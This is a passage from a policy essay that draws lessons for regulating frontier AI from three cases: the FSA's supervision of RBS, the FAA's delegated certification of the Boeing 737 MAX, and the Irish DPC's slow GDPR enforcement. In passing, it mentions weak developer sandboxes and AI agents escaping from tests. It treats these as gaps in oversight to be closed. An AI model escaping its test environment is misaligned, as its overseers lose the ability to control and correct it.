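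The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) warrants some caution because the regulator was judging itself, and at first it didn't want to. In December 2010 it thought a 298-word statement was enough, according to the Treasury Committee's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* (2012). The committee pressed for a full account and appointed two outside advisers to check it. The trade magazine Euromoney was still critical, titling its piece *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself*. But the review team, under the FSA's head of internal audit, was fairly hard on the agency's former leaders, and it had records that no outsider could have seen.

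### A small team for a very large bank

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Its liquidity is the cash it has, or can quickly raise from its assets, to pay debts as they fall due. The FSA's supervisors were supposed to check both, as well as the quality of the bank's loans and how well its managers controlled risk.

At the end of 2007 RBS employed 226,400 people and worked in more than 50 countries.

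| Date | FSA supervisors for RBS | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 | RBS was lending heavily on commercial property |
| October 2006 | 7.5 | RBS was expanding its trade in complex credit products |
| September 2007 | 5 | Another bank, Northern Rock, ran out of funding |
| October 2007 | 4.5 | RBS and its partners took over the Dutch bank ABN AMRO |
| October 2008 | 7 | RBS ran out of funding |
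| June 2011 | 23 | RBS was largely in public ownership |

The figures for 2007 and 2008 count half the staff of a team that also supervised Barclays. The FSA had merged the two banks' teams in February 2007 under a strategy of "fewer, better staff". One person then covered the investment banking of both banks. When that person left in September 2007, the FSA did not find a replacement until the end of April 2008, and a colleague covered the job until then on top of other duties. Other members of the team went to work on the wider crisis. As a result, the team was at its smallest in the month that RBS completed the biggest takeover in banking history.

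The supervisors held 511 meetings with RBS between January 2005 and the bank's collapse, more than two a week.

### What the supervisors knew and left alone

In 2005 RBS's supervisors identified its commercial property lending as a key risk because it was large and growing fast. They considered capping the bank's commercial lending, but decided that growth targets were a matter for its board. Instead they asked for better stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession. RBS's leaders showed little interest in these tests, and the supervisors never reconsidered a cap. Between 2007 and 2010 RBS wrote off £32.5 billion on its loans, much of it on commercial property.

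The supervisors were also worried that the chief executive, Fred Goodwin, dominated the bank and that its board did not challenge him enough. They closed that issue in 2006. In 2005 they had shown Goodwin a draft of their letter to the board, as was common practice, and he had proposed changes. The FSA's reviewers think the supervisors should have refused two of those changes, which may have softened the warning about corporate lending.

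The clearest example is the estimate RBS had to make in 2007 of how much capital it needed to cover its risks. Banks almost always chose an amount that would be enough in at least 99.5% of the outcomes in their models, and the usual standard was 99.9%. RBS chose 96%, which, taken at face value, means its losses would exceed its capital about one year in 25, instead of one year in 1,000 under the usual standard.

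The supervisors noticed and made RBS repeat the calculation at 99.9%. The capital it needed on top of the basic minimum rose from £4 billion to £7.1 billion. But the supervisors decided not to require this amount, because it was much more than other banks had to hold and such a big jump from the old rules would need "some explaining as to why we so massively underestimated" the bank's risks. They set a lower temporary figure and planned to settle the final one within six months, but missed that deadline.

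The reviewers consider this decision reasonable as a stopgap. They also doubt that another £3.1 billion would have saved RBS, and they are probably right, since the £12 billion it raised from shareholders in 2008 wasn't enough. But the supervisors had found the problem, understood it and calculated its size, so more expertise would not obviously have led to a different decision.

The FSA knew much less about RBS's liquidity, partly because it had chosen not to examine it closely. It had recognised in 2003 that its liquidity rules had gaps, but in April 2004 it dropped a plan to consult on new rules. The existing rules concentrated on sterling, while RBS borrowed heavily in other currencies. The reviewers estimate that in August 2008 RBS held between 18% and 32% of the liquid assets that a later international standard would have required.

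### The takeover of ABN AMRO

RBS told the FSA in April 2007 that it and its partners intended to bid for ABN AMRO. RBS would pay for its share mainly with borrowed money, most of it short-term. Because the bid was contested, ABN AMRO gave the bidders little information, mostly two lever arch folders and a CD, and the FSA knew this too.

That spring its staff took great care to treat RBS and the rival bidder, Barclays, equally. They spent much less effort on how the purchase would affect RBS's capital and liquidity. They examined RBS's commodities joint venture of the same year in more detail than the purchase, although the venture made no material difference to the bank's overall risk.

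Northern Rock's collapse in September 2007 prompted the FSA's chairman and chief executive to ask their staff for a closer look at RBS's planned takeover. The staff correctly identified the main danger, that RBS might be unable to renew its overnight borrowing, but called it "very unlikely". The two men decided not to intervene, partly because doing so might have frightened the markets. The deal closed on 17 October. Eight days later the FSA sent RBS its regular letter on risks, but left the takeover's risks for a later assessment. Within a year, RBS could not renew its overnight borrowing and failed.

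The reviewers believe the FSA should have acted in the spring but was reasonable to leave the deal alone in the autumn. The Treasury Committee disagreed about the autumn and wanted a regulator confident enough to intervene even if that caused some short-term instability. The committee has the better argument about what a regulator is for, though its members were writing four years after the crash and did not have to make the decision during a bank run.

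The limits of the FSA's legal powers explain only a little of this. RBS did not need the FSA's approval to buy a foreign bank. But if the FSA had concluded that the purchase threatened RBS's capital or liquidity, it could have told RBS to raise more capital before making an offer.

### What ministers asked for

In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then Chancellor, promised a new model of regulation with "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Two days later the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, expressed concern in a speech about heavy-handed supervision by the FSA. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure him that the agency was proportionate, pointing out that it had only six people supervising HSBC, one of the largest British banks. This was a fraction of the number American regulators used for banks of that size.

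In a letter to the Prime Minister, the head of the FSA presented its small team as a virtue. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object. This makes the team's size clearer evidence of deliberate policy than it usually would be.

The FSA seldom called its own approach "light touch", but in 2006 it introduced a similar policy called the "regulatory dividend", under which well-run banks that dealt openly with the FSA would receive less intensive supervision. RBS earned the dividend in 2006 and 2007, and the number of problems that the FSA wanted it to resolve fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007. The FSA had also publicly promised not to use its individual reviews to claw back the capital savings that banks expected from new international rules.

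Cooperative enforcement is a poor description of what the FSA was doing with RBS. The regulatory dividend looks a little like Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but a regulator following the pyramid would have moved to tougher measures when RBS stalled over the stress tests, and the FSA rewarded the bank instead.

The evidence of political pressure is limited because the speeches were about regulation in general, not about how much capital RBS should hold. The reviewers think it "almost certain" that stricter proposals before the summer of 2007 would have met with extensive complaints. That is plausible, but the FSA never made such proposals, so nobody knows how hard ministers would have resisted. The FSA was also explaining its own failure, which gave it an obvious reason to mention the pressure it was under. The Treasury Committee blamed the FSA's leaders regardless of that pressure.

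### Mistaken beliefs and a trusting routine

Ignorance played a large part, but mostly because the FSA misjudged facts it had or could have obtained. Regulators, bankers and investors widely believed that financial innovation had made the system safer. The FSA's specialists spent much of 2006 and 2007 checking the models that banks would use to calculate their capital under the new international rules. RBS could have more than a hundred such models. Its separate models of trading risk relied on data from calmer markets, and after August 2007 the bank's trading results on some days were eight times larger than those models had allowed for.

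The FSA's leaders shared this optimism. Their board's records from January 2006 to July 2007 list 400 major topics and reported items, of which seven related to the soundness of banks. After a series of scandals over pensions and mortgages, the board focused mostly on how firms treated their customers. Non-executive members later told the reviewers that they had considered the risks to banks manageable.

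These beliefs supported the light-touch policy, since there is little reason to watch a bank closely if markets will correct its mistakes. The policy also made the beliefs harder to correct, because a team of five could not examine a huge trading business in detail and relied on RBS's managers to tell it what was wrong.

That reliance was also routine at the FSA. A separate department collected capital and liquidity figures and alerted the supervisors only when a bank broke a rule. The reviewers found no breach of the basic minimum for capital, so for years the figures triggered no alert. The Dutch central bank, which had to approve the takeover, believed that the FSA was adding its own knowledge to the answers it passed on from RBS. The reviewers saw no evidence that the FSA's supervisors did this or knew that anyone expected it.

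The reviewers concluded that the supervisors had largely done what their superiors expected of them. Much of this routine was new and deliberate. Senior managers had introduced the regulatory dividend only a year before the takeover, to make supervision lighter. Inertia explains the handling of the takeover itself better than it explains the routine. In the summer of 2007 the supervisors carried on with their scheduled review of RBS, and their managers did not set up a separate team for the takeover, which was not in the schedule.

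### After the crash

By June 2011 the FSA had 23 people supervising RBS and had increased its risk specialists from 87 to 253. More than 50 supervisors and specialists examined the bank between July 2010 and March 2011. The FSA also abolished the regulatory dividend and began regular, detailed checks of the largest banks' capital, liquidity and business plans, whether or not anything seemed wrong. Its staff sometimes sat in on board meetings to see whether anyone challenged the chief executive.

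The FSA also became more willing to intervene. When another firm proposed a major foreign acquisition in 2010, the FSA set up a team of specialists early and made the firm hold more capital. It did so with powers it already had in 2007.

The timing of the FSA's reforms makes it difficult to say which explanation they support. The FSA launched its main reform programme in April 2008, when the law had not changed and Brown, who had promised a "limited touch", was Prime Minister. The FSA acted soon after it learned of the problem, which fits the ignorance explanation. But politicians had learned the same lesson from Northern Rock's collapse, and few of them were still asking for less supervision of banks.

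Banks' own practice is harder to measure than the FSA's, but it clearly changed on capital. In early April 2008 RBS reported that its capital ratio had probably slipped to 9.01%, just below the 9.10% that the FSA had set for it. Within a week the FSA's chief executive told Goodwin that the FSA needed a written commitment from RBS to raise money from shareholders, and the bank announced the £12 billion share issue that month. RBS knew that it was short of capital, so the FSA does not deserve all the credit, but the episode suggests that the FSA had more influence over the bank than it had been using.

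New international rules then required the largest banks to hold high-quality capital of at least 9.5% of their risk-weighted assets or face limits on dividends. RBS had about 2% on that definition at the end of 2007, and the FSA believed the rules would have stopped it from bidding for ABN AMRO. There is less evidence on whether bankers became more careful in ways that capital ratios don't measure. The reviewers did not assess how well the reforms worked, and the FSA was cautious about claiming that anyone could measure a bank's culture accurately.

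The FSA's earlier leniency also made punishment harder. The FSA took no disciplinary action against RBS or any of its executives. One executive, Johnny Cameron, agreed to give up full-time work in finance but admitted no breach. The FSA's lawyers had to judge the bank's conduct by what was reasonable at the time, including what the FSA had known and how it had responded. The AI Office's private dialogues carry a similar risk. If its staff hear about a weak sandbox and don't object, the developer's lawyers will probably cite that later.

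### Regulators elsewhere missed it too

The best argument against blaming light touch is that countries without such a policy did no better. American regulators used far more people to supervise each large bank, yet the crisis began with American mortgages. In April 2007 the FSA's risk committee noted that the US authorities expected no wider damage from the riskiest of these loans. The Dutch central bank had concerns about the bid for ABN AMRO but let it go ahead with conditions. Fortis, one of RBS's partners in the deal, needed a rescue shortly before RBS did. Regulators from many countries had jointly written the capital rules that proved inadequate.

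The United States is an imperfect comparison, because many American politicians also favoured light regulation in those years. But the objection is strong for the crisis as a whole. Almost nobody in authority expected a collapse on that scale, and a few more supervisors in London probably would not have prevented it.

The FSA's failure to foresee the crisis explains why it thought disaster unlikely, but the light-touch policy better explains why it asked RBS for so little protection in case it was wrong. The FSA didn't need to foresee a global crisis to hold RBS to the same 99.9% standard as other banks, or to ask how RBS could value a huge foreign bank from two folders and a CD. Supervisors require banks to keep a margin of safety because nobody can predict the next crisis.

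Once the FSA abandoned light-touch supervision, it could tell a bank to hold a specific amount of capital and check the figure in the bank's regular returns. An AI regulator that made the same change would still have to work out what to ask for, because there is no agreed measure of how secure a frontier developer's test environment is.

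## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX: oversight delegated to the manufacturer

Aviation has the detailed technical standards that AI regulation lacks, and under American law no new airliner may carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor set off software that the FAA had not properly understood. By the end of the MAX's development, Boeing's own employees were handling most of the certification tasks.

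The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. But the committee received about 600,000 pages of records, and much of the report's evidence comes from the two organisations' own emails, slides and surveys.

### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

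American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people at the company that makes the aircraft. For the 737 MAX, these were Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, who were supposed to represent the FAA when they checked the design against the rules. Delegation was meant to let the FAA's own engineers concentrate on the riskiest items, such as new or safety-critical systems. The FAA remained responsible for the final certificate.

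Regulators have good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know an aircraft better than any outsider, and aircraft have become much more complex. The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere do the same. Flying also became very safe in that time. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year. With that record, few people would have taken seriously a warning in 2016 that the system was dangerous.

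The FAA set up its current programme in 2005. It let companies do more kinds of certification work and gave the FAA less say over which employees did it. In 2012, Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification, including inconsistent readings of rules. One of the resulting committee's two chairs worked on Boeing's delegation programme, and the FAA expanded delegation in response to the committee's recommendations. This looks a little like capture as Wei and colleagues define it, although a company has a fair complaint if two FAA offices read a rule differently.

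In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. A joint review by several countries' aviation authorities found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, of whom only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 23 engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer. The aviation authorities doubted that the office had enough engineers even for the tasks the FAA had kept.

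Boeing surveyed the representatives in November 2016, and 39% of those who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure". Roughly 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position relative to the wing, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it. On the Indonesian flight this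 happened more than 20 times.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared this |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training; an authorised representative agreed | No evidence that the representative passed this on |
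| December 2015 | A representative asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS | Boeing kept the single-sensor design, which the FAA later certified |
| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed; hours later Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The FAA agreed, but the officials who did so learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
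| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not tell the FAA |

FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. Boeing recorded the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. But no rule required Boeing to give the result to the FAA.

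Boeing had a large financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so this requirement could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2015, by comparison, Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $12 million to settle 13 investigations, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement.

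Boeing also made the most important judgement about risk, which was whether MCAS was a safety-critical system. It did not classify MCAS as one, so the FAA scrutinised the software less. After the 2016 redesign, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Even the chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

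### Between the two crashes

The Indonesian crash gave the FAA a reason to study MCAS properly. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, it issued an emergency directive on what pilots should do if a bad sensor reading moved the stabiliser. The directive did not name MCAS. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the flaw could cause as many as 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Boeing briefed the FAA the same month on how it had developed and certified the system. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

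By then the FAA knew that the flaw could kill people and roughly how often. Fifteen crashes over several decades would mean one every few years, so officials may have thought the risk was acceptable for a few months. That judgement depended heavily on pilots reacting correctly, and the FAA had apparently still not seen the ten-second test. Besides lacking information it should have had, the FAA was willing to take too much risk.

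After the Ethiopian crash on 10 March 2019, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Their regulators had no obvious advantage over the FAA in understanding MCAS, but they were willing to stop flights before anyone had established the cause. The FAA waited for evidence that the two crashes were similar and grounded the plane on 13 March.

### Where the FAA's ignorance came from

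The FAA lacked this knowledge even though the problem was easy to understand. A sensor can fail, and software that relies on it will act on a false reading. Boeing's engineers raised this in a short email, and an FAA engineer who had seen it would have understood the problem at once.

Boeing withheld information, most clearly about an alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert was part of the certified design, so Boeing had to deliver it in working order. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the planes. An authorised representative agreed to wait until 2020 for a fix, and Boeing delivered about 200 MAX planes, most of them without a working alert, before the first crash.

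But deceit by Boeing explains only part of what the FAA missed. The committee accepts that in some cases the representatives broke no FAA rule by staying silent. The FAA had given them work its own engineers would otherwise have done, and they answered to managers who wanted the plane finished on time. Several of them noticed the problems that mattered but raised them with colleagues at Boeing instead of the FAA. In that sense, delegation caused much of the FAA's ignorance, because the FAA relied on people who had reasons not to report risks.

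The FAA's leaders had also heard warnings about this arrangement. In 2011 the inspector general reported that some FAA offices did not deal effectively with representatives who performed poorly. In 2015 he found that the FAA had no proper method for deciding how many staff it needed to oversee delegation, and that its inspectors' findings often concerned paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions warned that a planned reorganisation would cut its engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. The unions had jobs to protect, but they were right to warn in their report that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always judge its own designs correctly.

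This makes the case look more like the FSA's supervision of RBS than like a simple lack of expertise. Both agencies relied on a company's own staff to report problems, and both had chosen to check little themselves. The FAA also sometimes knew about a problem and sided with Boeing anyway. The committee describes FAA managers overruling their own specialists about rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on Boeing's 787. More engineers would not have helped in those cases. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

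Weak rules contributed as well. The MAX was the twelfth variant of a plane the FAA first certified in 1967, and the procedure for variants focuses on what has changed. The joint review warned that this can miss the effect of a small change on the whole aircraft and its crew. The Transportation Department's Inspector General also found that FAA guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to existing models. But an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary said that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. The committee may be right, because a stricter procedure would still have depended on what Boeing's employees told the FAA.

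Safety frameworks at AI companies share a weakness with the 737 MAX's certification, because the company itself makes the judgement that determines how closely anyone will check it. Boeing's decision that MCAS was not safety-critical reduced the FAA's scrutiny, and a developer's decision that its model is below a risk threshold can exempt the model from stricter safeguards. But Boeing at least needed a certificate before it could sell the plane, and its representatives formally owed a duty to the FAA.

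Aviation also has accident investigators independent of both the company and the regulator. After a battery fire on a 787 in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for a poor design and the FAA for failing to notice it. No comparable body investigates cases in which an AI agent escapes from a test.

### The 2020 law and the door panel

In response to the crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over which of their employees act on its behalf. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished MAX is safe to fly. FAA inspectors have issued them since 2019.

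After the reforms, the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives and was short of engineering resources, according to an inspector general's finding reported in Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), called the findings a "disturbing reminder" of how much work remained. The act also required new airliners to have a modern system for alerting crews after a two-year deadline, but in December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for two unfinished versions of the MAX in return for other safety changes.

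In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel and put it back without the bolts that secure it. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing. It also faulted the FAA for not making Boeing correct repeated problems of this kind.

The MCAS reforms were mostly about design, whereas this failure happened during assembly. But the FAA had known about bad workmanship at Boeing for years. The problems covered by the investigations that Boeing settled in 2015 included tools left inside aircraft and millions of badly shaped fasteners. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had not kept some of its promises under the settlement, and that the FAA had not used its right to demand more money.

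### The production limit

After the panel failure, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026) calls this "unprecedented". The FAA relaxed the limit and several other restrictions over the next two and a half years.

| Date | What the FAA allowed Boeing to do |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Build no more than 38 MAX planes a month |
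| May 2025 | Keep its delegated powers for another three years |
| September 2025 | Issue airworthiness certificates for some planes in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Build 42 a month |
| May 2026 | Build 47 a month |
| July 2026 | Issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 planes |

The production limit gave the FAA much more influence than its fines did. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency sought $3.1 million for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the panel failure. At an illustrative price of $50 million per MAX, building five more a month would bring in $3 billion a year, nearly a thousand times the proposed fines. The FAA could also check compliance easily by counting finished planes, and Boeing could get the limit raised only by showing the agency that its factories were under control.

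News reports differ on whether a formal production limit still exists. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that the FAA lifted it in October 2025, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes output as "capped" at 42 in May 2026. The difference was small in practice because Boeing still went through an FAA review before increasing production to 47.

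There are signs that Boeing's practice changed. According to AviationPros, its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company could not build 57 planes a month at its main factory "with our current safety and quality processes", although it had once hoped to. He was speaking at an investor conference and had good reason to sound responsible, but he was also explaining why Boeing needed another assembly line. By September 2026 the FAA was no longer the main obstacle to faster production. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes the delay in reaching a steady 47 planes a month to a shortage of wings.

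The FAA tested part of the delegation programme before restoring it. From 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that, after eight months, quality findings were comparable whoever had issued the certificates. The design was sensible because both sides inspected planes from the same factories in the same period. Its weakness is that Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison and knew that their company wanted its powers back. The FAA's announcement also gave no figures. The test covered the inspection of finished planes, so it provides little evidence of whether a representative would report a flaw like the one in MCAS today.

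Relaxing the rules does not necessarily mean enforcement is weak. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid requires a regulator to ease off when a company improves, and the FAA did so in steps, with reviews along the way. It also took longer than Boeing wanted to approve the smallest MAX. The approval came in August 2026, after years of extra testing and design changes and nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled the plane (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

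The 2024 failure has therefore produced more lasting enforcement than the 2015 settlement did, though three years is a short time in aviation. The crashes in 2018 and 2019 also led to strict measures at first, but the FAA still missed the problems in Boeing's factory. The American government also now has a strong interest in Boeing's sales. The Spokesman-Review notes that orders for Boeing planes have featured prominently in President Trump's trade agreements.

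The next test is Boeing's new assembly line near Seattle. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from there. If the audit finds serious problems, the FAA will have to decide whether to hold up planes that airlines are already waiting for.

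## Data protection in Ireland: clear powers and slow procedure

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took nearly eight years to fine Google for how it tracked people's movements, whereas the FAA limited Boeing's production in the same month that the door panel blew out. The DPC enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which covers many of the same companies as the AI Act. Since May 2018, the GDPR has allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with 3% under the AI Act. Weak powers can't explain the delay, so the DPC's record is a good test of the inertia explanation.

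### Why the cases go to Dublin

A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one privacy regulator, in the country where it has its main European base. Most large technology companies have chosen Ireland, according to an AFP report in NDTV, *European Union Fines Google $462 Million For Data Location Breach*. Under this arrangement, known as the one-stop shop, companies don't have to answer to a separate regulator in every country for the same conduct. People can still complain to their own national authority, which passes the case on. About two thirds of the cross-border complaints led by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) came through another national authority.

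The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out what happens next. The DPC investigates, shows the company its provisional findings and considers the reply. It then sends a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned, which can object. The DPC must either amend the draft to meet an objection or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The Board's ruling binds the DPC, which then issues the final decision.

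Even then, the DPC cannot collect a fine until an Irish court has confirmed it. If the company appeals, collection waits for the appeal.

### The record in numbers

| Year of decision | Fines imposed | Paid by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |
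| 2025 | €531 million | €125,000 |

The figures up to 2024 come from articles in The Irish Times (2026) and the Roscommon Herald, both titled *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines*, and those for 2025 come from the DPC. Companies and public bodies had paid about half a cent of every euro they were fined, and nearly all of that came from a single €17 million fine on Meta. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the total imposed had risen to about €4.5 billion, while the total paid was still barely €20 million.

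The DPC finishes few large cases. It issued 11 inquiry decisions in 2024, according to a press release reproduced in *Ireland’s Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (Dissent, 2025). In 2025 it issued ten final decisions, seven of them cross-border, and ended the year with 87 open inquiries, 53 of them cross-border. At seven a year, the DPC would need more than seven years to finish the 53 cross-border inquiries, though it also issued 92 provisional decisions in 2025, so its pace may improve.

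Complaints are arriving faster than the DPC can close them. New cases of all kinds rose by 45% in 2025 to 16,160, partly because people now use AI to write their complaints. The DPC received 315 valid cross-border complaints about companies for which it is the lead regulator, and concluded 208.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.1 million, about €1 million more than the year before. It has asked for €10 million more to hire people, so its leaders evidently think it is understaffed. But the DPC has not always been short of money. In 2020, when several of the slowest cases were already open, it had €4.6 million left over to return to the treasury, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Vote 44 Data Protection Commission*. The pandemic may have slowed hiring that year.

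### Eight years on Google's location data

In November 2018, consumer groups from eight countries complained about how Google got people to agree to location tracking. The DPC announced its decision on 21 September 2026. The Greek group EKPIZO, one of the complainants, gives the main dates in Dnews' *Πρόστιμο 403 εκατ. ευρώ στην Google για παρακολούθηση τοποθεσίας των χρηστών*.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
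|---|---|---|
| The DPC takes over as lead regulator | November 2018 to July 2019 | 8 months |
| It opens a formal inquiry | July 2019 to February 2020 | 7 months |
| It investigates and sends other authorities a preliminary draft | February 2020 to August 2023 | 3 years 6 months |
| It reaches a final decision | August 2023 to September 2026 | 3 years 1 month |

Other countries' authorities can account for only part of this delay. They received nothing they could object to until August 2023, after nearly five years. From then on, the GDPR gives them four weeks to object to a formal draft, and a dispute before the Board should add a few months at most. The remaining time could have gone on Google's replies, informal talks between regulators, or a file waiting for attention in Dublin. The published dates don't distinguish between these explanations.

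The DPC fined Google €403 million for conduct between May 2018 and February 2020. Such a long delay makes a fine much cheaper, because a company earning 8% a year on its money would have needed to set aside only about €218 million in 2018 to have €403 million eight years later. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that late enforcement "can be as harmful as no enforcement at all".

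### Slow with Irish public bodies too

The DPC's annual report suggests that it is not noticeably faster with organisations that have little economic importance to Ireland and whose cases need no consultation abroad. Critics have long suspected that Ireland goes easy on technology companies because they employ many people there and pay a large share of its corporation tax, but if that were the main reason for the delays, these other cases should move faster.

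A Dublin education authority reported a data breach in November 2018, and the DPC fined it €125,000 in June 2025. The University of Limerick reported the last of 12 breaches in January 2020 and was fined €98,000 in December 2025. The most telling case is a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. The DPC opened an inquiry in October 2019 and finished its investigation reports in March 2021, but took another four years and nine months to send the health service a draft decision. It had already investigated the facts, no foreign regulator was involved, and no minister had an obvious reason to protect the laboratory's computer security from criticism.

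These are only a handful of cases, and the work on large technology companies may have taken staff away from them. But they fit the inertia explanation well. The DPC knew about the problems and had the power to act, yet it handled the cases slowly whichever organisation was involved.

The inquiry into Tinder, the dating app, falls somewhere in between. The DPC opened it on its own initiative in January 2020 and fined Tinder €11 million in November 2026 (Infobae, *Irlanda multó a Tinder con 11 millones de euros*, 2026). The DPC examined whether a tool for downloading one's own data gave people less than it promised. Some of this must have been quite easy to check, since the DPC could compare a user's download with what the company held.

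### When other countries forced higher fines

In several early cases, the DPC wanted to fine a company far less than its counterparts thought right, and the Board overruled it. The final amounts below are from *Potential windfalls from data protection fines* (2024) by the Fiscal Council, Ireland's budget watchdog.

| Case | What the DPC first proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, on what it told users, 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
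| Facebook, on targeted advertising, 2022 | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, on sending data to the US, 2023 | No fine | €1.2 billion |

The DPC's highest proposals totalled €86 million, while the final fines totalled more than €1.6 billion. Procedure can't explain that difference, because the DPC had finished its work and preferred a milder result.

The Facebook case concerned Meta's legal basis for using personal data as well as the size of the fine. The DPC's draft had accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users entitled it to use their data for targeted advertising, but the Board rejected this. If the DPC's view had prevailed, Meta could have kept the legal basis for its main source of income and paid a modest fine for not explaining it clearly.

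The transfer case is weaker evidence of leniency, because the DPC wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, which could have hurt the company more than a fine. The DPC argued that adding a fine to the order would be disproportionate.

The DPC also sued the Board, which had told it in December 2022 to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. It argued that the Board could not order it to open new investigations, and the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025. An independent regulator has a legitimate interest in deciding what it investigates, but the DPC spent two years disputing whether it had to look at a practice that already worried other regulators.

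None of this shows that Irish politicians asked for leniency, and there is no Irish equivalent of the FSA's reassuring letter to the Prime Minister. A regulator that talks to the same companies every week may come to find their arguments reasonable without any political pressure. The government also has some financial interest in enforcement, because the fines go to the Irish treasury, but a one-off payment probably matters less to it than decades of tax and jobs.

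More recent cases fit the favouritism claim less well. The other authorities agreed to the DPC's €530 million fine on TikTok in April 2025. The DPC's fines that year came to almost half of the €1.15 billion that MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* reports for all national authorities. A large share is to be expected because the DPC regulates the largest companies, but it would be unlikely if the DPC were still protecting them. The DPC may have become stricter partly because the Board had overruled it so often.

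### The DPC's reply

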